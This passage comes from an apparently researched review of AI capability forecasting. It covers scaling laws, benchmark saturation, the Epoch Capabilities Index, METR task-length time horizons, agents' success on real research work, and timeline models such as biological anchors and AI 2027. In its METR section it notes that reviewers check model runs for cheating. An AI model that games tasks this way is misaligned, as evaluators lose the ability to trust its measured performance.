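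Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. They agreed that the loss on correct answers improved in small models whose scores did not. But they noted that abrupt gains also occur in classification tasks, where no multi-step answer can hide partial progress, and that the loss did not predict the scale at which a score would start to rise. The scoring-rule argument still applies to some classification tasks, because a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option until it overtakes the others. But the argument does not solve the forecasting problem, because the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, as when someone needs a correct proof and has no use for one with nine good steps out of ten.

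Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. For example, a model that assigns 40% probability to the right option will choose it if the three wrong options get 20% each, but not if one of them gets 50%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options change with scale.

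Some changes may still be abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the scoring-rule criticism, so it uses continuous internal measurements instead of accuracy thresholds, but it still reports discontinuous behaviour. The evidence so far suggests that many sudden jumps in scores reflect gradual improvement, but does not show that all of them do.

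### Predicting task scores

OpenAI made an early forecast of a task score while training GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. One extended a power law with a minimum loss, L = aCᵇ + c, from models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted its final loss on OpenAI's own code accurately. The other concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and used models with at most a thousandth of the compute:

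−mean of ln(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. In a made-up example, the left side is 3.2, 2.4 and 1.8 for three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. It falls by about a quarter each time, and at that rate three more tenfold increases would bring it to 0.76. The typical pass rate (the geometric mean) would then be 47%, compared with 4%, 9% and 17% for the three smaller models.

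OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI made these predictions for each group, not for GPT-4's overall score of 67%, and the method only works for problems that small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had got worse with scale.

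Most researchers can't afford a series of training runs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing public models instead. They found that three combinations of standard test scores captured about 97% of the differences between models, and that one general score captured nearly 80%. Their method has two parts:

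S = θ × log C + ν
task score = σ(β·S + α)

Here S is a model's set of general ability scores, and σ is the S-shaped function that also appears in reward models. Each family of models has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability from the same compute, but all families share the second equation. Ruan and colleagues fitted that equation only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, then used it to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent. They also used small models to predict several supposedly emergent abilities. However, the GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so it shows that results on one kind of test can predict results on another, which is easier than predicting the performance of a model that nobody has trained.

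Another common method predicts loss from compute, then predicts score from loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a version that uses the loss on the test questions, which avoids part of the mismatch between general text and the task. Errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated the best score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 7,000 model versions and, for each of six tests, fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated best score is 83% for following instructions and 54% for difficult competition mathematics.

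To test whether the curves hold over time, they fitted each one to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four tests, between 96% and 100% of the newer models stayed below the curve, close to the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve. These checks reached only about three months ahead and did not extend to larger amounts of compute, so they are weak evidence about forecasts over several years.

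The most direct answer to the problem of zero scores comes from van Adrichem and colleagues. They make a test easier by giving the model hints, such as part of a worked solution, and then fit a curve to compute and hints together. In its simplest form it is:

score = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

H is the amount of help. Suppose the sum in brackets is −6 for a small model without hints, and rises by 5 with a full hint and by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute. The small model scores 0.2% without hints, which is hard to distinguish from zero, but 27% with the full hint. Hinted scores from several small models show how compute affects performance, and setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without hints. For a model with 1,000 times the small model's compute, the forecast is 4.7%.

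In their main experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a 10²³ FLOP model on school-level mathematics problems to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law was off by 13. Across several model families and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The 3-point result relied on hints from a stronger model that could see the solutions, though simpler hints can be made from the solutions alone. The main results also exclude any test on which every model in a family scored zero, so the method's accuracy on tasks that no existing model can do is unknown.

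### Forecasts for a recipe, not for new recipes

A scaling law describes one recipe, which includes the network design, the kind of data and the training method. It can predict how much a larger compute budget will improve that recipe's results, and developers can use small runs to compare two recipes before choosing one for a large run. A scaling law cannot predict when someone will invent a better recipe or how much better it will be. A law fitted only to pre-trained models would not have predicted the large gain in mathematics that DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also has scaling curves, but researchers could fit them only after the method worked.

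Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their curves. A new recipe could raise the score achievable with the same compute, and forecasters would notice only when newer models exceeded the curve more often than expected. This is already happening in mathematics. Forecasters can include an estimate of algorithmic efficiency if they assume that recipes will keep improving at the past rate, but that estimate comes from a historical trend, not from the scaling law.

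Scaling laws also don't predict when models will reach a given loss. If training compute grows 5× a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and the published Chinchilla formula predicts that loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.86 in that time. This assumes that developers keep paying for the compute and find about three times as much text of similar quality.

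## Measuring capability over time: combined indices and task length

Scaling laws relate performance to compute, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast the best models have improved from year to year. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, so a long record needs a measure that outlasts them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. Both show faster progress since 2024, but 2026 data on models doing real work give much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do.

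### Saturation

A benchmark can compare two models only if at least one of them scores between the benchmark's floor and ceiling. In the study behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, although GPT-2 was the much better model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of what pronouns refer to. WinoGrande is saturated, meaning that models score too close to its ceiling for it to separate them.

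If the best score on a benchmark rises from 70% to 90% in a year, extending the trend gives an impossible 110% the year after. Researchers replace saturated tests with harder ones, but a score of 40% on the new test is not comparable to 90% on the old one, so each trend line ends after a few years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2035, because tests hard enough to challenge those models do not exist yet.

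### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI uses a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In the version by Ho and colleagues, a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped (logistic) function as in reward models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how similar the questions are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and scores go from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of ability.

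Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 120. Model P scores 50% on it, so its ability is 120. Model Q scores 88%, which corresponds to an ability of 140, because σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. Model Q scores 27% on the harder benchmark. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, that benchmark's difficulty must be 150. Model R is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which gives it an ability of 160.

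| Model | Ability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 120) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| Q | 140 | 88% | 27% |
| R | 160 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

P and R were tested on different benchmarks, but Q was tested on both, so P and R can be placed on the same scale, 40 points apart. The table also shows how saturation shrinks differences on the easier benchmark, where the 20-point gap in ability between Q and R produces a difference of 10 percentage points, compared with 46 on the harder one.

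With real data, a program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, so a model at 160 is ten points better than one at 150 but not 7% better in any useful sense.

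The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force the index to rise steadily over time. It assumes a single number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet.

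### The trend in the ECI

Epoch AI used data from September 2026 to fit one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The fitted lines rise by 6 index points a year for the models without reasoning and 14 for the reasoning models.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | Without reasoning |
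| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 | Without reasoning |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | Reasoning |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | Reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | Reasoning |

On a benchmark with the slope of 0.1 used above, a model that scores 50% would score 65% if it gained 6 points and 80% if it gained 14.

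The faster line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from Epoch AI of 166.2 to 176.3 for a record-setting model. The interval accounts for the uncertainty in each model's score and the scatter of past models around the line, but it assumes that the line continues. In mid-August 2026 the line stood at 164.5, while the best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June. This shortfall does not indicate a slowdown, because it lies within the interval and some earlier records also stood for more than three months.

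The lines are based on only 10 models without reasoning and 13 with it. The classification is also crude, since Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Single developers can progress at a different pace from the frontier as a whole. Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

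### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Two straight lines will always fit past data at least as well as one, so the steeper second line could be an accident of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April by checking which curves predict data they were not fitted to. It compared eight curves on each of four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2.

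| Curve | Formula (y is the measure, t the time in years) |
|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt |
| Two straight lines | separate a and b for models with and without reasoning |
| Line with a possible bend | the fitting program decides whether and where it bends |
| Slowly steepening line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
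| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) |

The researchers fitted each curve to the early models only and measured how far its predictions were from the later models' results. They then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. A very flexible curve can follow every bump in past data, but that doesn't improve its predictions in this test if the bumps were noise.

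Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

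The result is good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics. In both fields a program can check the answer, as reinforcement learning requires, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere. The test also can't separate the possible causes, because within the same few months developers increased reinforcement learning, written reasoning and the compute used to answer questions.

It also leaves the long-run forecast uncertain. Several of the steepening curves predicted the next six months about as well as the two lines did. Over five years their forecasts would be very different, since the hyperbola reaches infinity at the date t₀ while a straight line rises at a constant rate.

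### Measuring ability in human working time

An ECI of 160 does not show what a model can do. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure with a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals to do them as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that a task which took one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as one hour. Each model then attempts every task six times with tools for running code, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits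 a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and a and b are constants for that model. In a made-up example, t is in minutes, a is 4.2 and b is 0.6. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, and the time horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so log₂ t = 4.69 and the horizon is 26 minutes. The same model can have a horizon of about two hours or under half an hour, depending on the success rate chosen.

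The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The time horizon also does not add up the lengths of separate tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is partly an average over tasks that a model can and cannot do. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps with only some of its failures.

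### How fast the time horizon has grown

METR's first study found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but growth in recent years looked faster.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
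|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (original estimates for the oldest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the difference between the two sets of tasks comes from changed estimates for existing models. The revised tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, which steepened the line between them. METR considers the new set an improvement but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

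In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for models rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range between GPT-4, in March 2023, and o1, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, so the growth in their horizons over that period overstates how much they improved.

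The flat stretch does not explain the growth that followed. By METR's revised estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon had doubled three times since o1 in just over 11 months, or once every 3.7 months, and was above 30 minutes throughout.

The ECI gives a similar pace. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85). As a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The agreement makes a mistake in either calculation less likely, but both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score.

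### Extrapolating from 12 hours

METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported. To project the horizon a year ahead, a forecaster multiplies it by 2 raised to the number of doublings in 12 months:

12 hours × 2^(12/7) ≈ 39 hours
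12 hours × 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 129 hours

The first line uses the long-run doubling time of 7 months. The second uses 3.5 months, which lies between METR's two estimates for models since 2024. The forecast is about one 40-hour week of work for the first line and a little over three for the second. The uncertain starting point affects the forecasts even more than the choice of doubling time.

| Horizon in February 2026 | One year later, doubling every 7 months | One year later, doubling every 3.5 months |
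|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 12 hours | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 66 hours | 217 hours | 711 hours |

The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% crossing to locate it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours in at least one attempt. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

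The next record-holder, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its tasks had become saturated 14 months after the first study, although the time horizon was meant to get around saturation.

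METR responded with harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update that covers work relevant to AI research. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially.

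### Objections to the time horizon

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers, because its tasks have answers that a program can score, involve no other people or agents, and in few cases penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

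METR concedes much of the point about tasks. Its studies found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, though from very different starting levels. These findings support a forecast that horizons will keep growing, but they give no basis for applying the 12-hour figure to other kinds of work.

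The people METR times are professionals with about five years of experience on average, most of them from leading universities. Several people typically attempt each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate. The choice of people affects the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 6 hours instead of 12, but the doubling time would not change. But an error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and METR has the fewest measured times for the longest tasks. Witkin's objection is therefore most serious for the most recent models.

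In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care METR had taken over its tasks but found it odd to measure difficulty by human time and to set the success threshold at 50%. On the first point, some tasks that take people hours are easy for a computer, but Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is still a good guide to how hard a task is for a model, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat.

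METR uses a 50% success threshold partly for statistical reasons. The fitted curve is most reliable near its middle. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar rate but is much shorter, at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Which figure is relevant depends on the use. A model that is right half the time is very useful to a mathematician with a proof checker, but much less useful to someone who cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

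### Task lengths in real work

In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well their own staff's AI agents perform. The tasks come from daily work on AI, so the figures are a more direct test of the objection that benchmarks are too tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at research tasks, with two success rates for each month, one for each of two ranges of task length. Rough time horizons can be calculated by fitting a logistic curve to each month's two rates, placing each rate at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

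| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon is several times shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a model from the spring, but its doubling time of about five months is within the range of METR's estimates. The implied 80% horizon hardly grew, though it is less certain than the 50% horizon because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to measure the success rates.

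In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes that the usual charts badly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's data are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Google's figure covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

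Some of this gap comes from the way each source measures length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times refer to its own researchers, this difference in familiarity alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. It would not explain why the 80% horizon has grown so slowly.

A likely reason is that success in real work depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If agents fail at certain kinds of work even when tasks are short, the average success rate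 can stay below 80% at almost any length. Progress on long tasks of other kinds would then raise the 50% horizon and leave the 80% horizon nearly unchanged.

METR's November update suggests that judgement is one such weakness. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack an automatic check, so they are hard to train for with reinforcement learning.

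Epoch AI tried a similar comparison on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest ECI, so a record score on the index does not yet mean that a model can match Epoch AI's staff at their work.

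## From a trend to a date: models that forecast advanced AI

A trend in compute or task length gives a date for advanced AI only if the forecaster also decides what level the trend has to reach. Most quantitative forecasts therefore have the same form. A quantity grows, the forecaster assumes a threshold, and the forecast is the date when the two meet. For steady exponential growth, the time left is:

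years = (log₁₀ threshold − log₁₀ current value) / (powers of ten per year)

Many models extrapolate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods. Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²⁶·⁷. If training compute grows 5× a year and methods become 3× as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15× a year, or about 1.2 powers of ten. Starting from Grok 4, it would reach the equivalent of 10³⁰ FLOP with 2025 methods in 3.3 / 1.2 = 2.75 years, and 10³⁵ FLOP in 6.9 years. If it grew 10× a year, reaching these thresholds would take 3.3 and 8.3 years.

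At a growth rate of 1.2 powers of ten a year, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by only ten months. But published thresholds differ by far more than a factor of ten, so much of the uncertainty in the date comes from the choice of threshold.

### Biological anchors

The best-known thresholds come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

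Cotra reasoned that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, so the computation that produced it may indicate how much an artificial system needs. Cotra counted that computation in several ways and called them biological anchors. Epoch AI summarises them as follows, with all figures referring to 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
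| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that computes about as much per second as the brain | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ | 65% in total |
| Genome | The same, but with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

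The three neural network versions differ in their effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts words gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might get none for months. The short version assumes between one second and 17 minutes of experience, the medium version up to 12 days, and the long version up to 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

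The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) uses thermodynamics instead and gives upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, less than a factor of ten below the anchor's estimate.

To turn these thresholds into dates, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, or roughly tenfold every two and a half years. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra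 rounded the median to 2050.

### Davidson's model of automated research

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the framework to include AI that helps with AI research before it reaches the threshold. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model divides hardware and software research into many tasks. It assumes a gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. As effective compute grows across this gap, AI does more of the research, which makes software more efficient and so raises effective compute further.

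The link between research and efficiency is a semi-endogenous growth model, which comes from economics. In its simplest form it is:

growth rate of A = k × Rᵏ¹ / Aᵏ²

A is software efficiency, R is the amount of research, and k, k₁ and k₂ are constants. Dividing by a power of A means that improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. If k₁ and k₂ are both 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the growth rate, but the growth rate falls back to its old level once efficiency has also doubled. Growth stays fast only if research keeps expanding, which automation could make possible.

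This addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by the writer Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 for Davidson's preferred settings and 2034 for GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI.

### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's review relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their largest error was on algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a tripling each year. Over five years, this difference alone makes effective compute 65 times larger than they forecast.

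Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition improved 1.7× a year. The report assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not optimise for it directly, as they could for a narrow test. Alexander argues that the report should have assumed faster progress instead. In his view, matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019 and most of the simple gains had been used up, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra also wrote that algorithmic progress had received less attention than any other part of the forecast.

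Epoch AI's figures imply total growth in effective compute of 10.7× a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to the medium-horizon threshold of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 11 years, around 2031. Correcting the growth rate therefore brings the date forward by roughly two decades without changing any anchor. Davidson's model also gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses newer data.

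By the same calculation, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2024, and no change comparable to the Industrial Revolution followed. This counts against the lowest anchor, but the higher ones remain untested.

### Are brain-based thresholds arbitrary?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the brain's computation reveals little about what an artificial system needs, because the two would use computation in different ways. *Bio Anchors* quotes his challenge to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the methods of 2006. If efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, so the extra computing power should make up for the older methods. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish ways to train deep networks. Some abilities may have no realistic threshold with old methods, and Cotra's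 thresholds all refer to the methods of 2020.

Forecasters had used the brain this way long before Cotra. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes this track record as surprisingly good compared with what others expected at the time.

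On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky defended the anchors as a rough range. He argued that AI models were likely to reach the size of the human brain within a decade or so, and that even the very high thresholds would probably become affordable this century. This is a reasonable case for taking the possibility of advanced AI this century seriously, but it does not help determine whether 2030 or 2050 is the more likely date.

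### Milestones

Newer models base their forecasts on the length of tasks AI can complete instead of on comparisons with the brain, and they predict the dates of narrower events than transformative AI. All but the last of the definitions below come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI that does as much as an AI company's programmers would if all were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and existed in 30 copies |
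| Automated coder (AC) | AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI that can do all AI research and makes human researchers unnecessary |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
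| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed definition; often AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people |

The AGI wording follows *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. The review cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

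Some forecasters also separate what AI can do from what people use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and only a 50% chance that it would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and an AI-run economy in the 2040s without contradiction.

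### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. One of the models behind it extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of task that a superhuman coder would have to handle. It also allows for AI speeding up research along the way. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts but close to what most of them considered the single most likely date, according to a comment by one of them in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*

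The threshold is again hard to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, later wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. How much the choice matters depends on whether each doubling takes the same amount of time. The table below starts from METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and assumes for illustration that the next doubling takes four months.

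| Threshold | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 15 months | 13 months |
| 100 years of work (200,000 hours) | 56 months | 31 months |
| Tasks of any length | never | 40 months |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time stays below 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, however many doublings there are. The paper argues that such a curve is plausible because AI can be expected to outperform people at tasks of every length eventually, which means the horizon must reach infinity at some date.

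Critics replied that the shape of this curve largely determines the answer. Even a one-minute horizon would become infinite in 40 months if its next doubling took four months, so the current level of ability hardly affects the forecast. The argument for the curve also does not establish when doubling times start to shrink or by how much. With median settings, the AI 2027 model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and in September 2028 if they stayed constant.

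The forecasters also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025), a company that worked on the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected.

### The AI Futures Model

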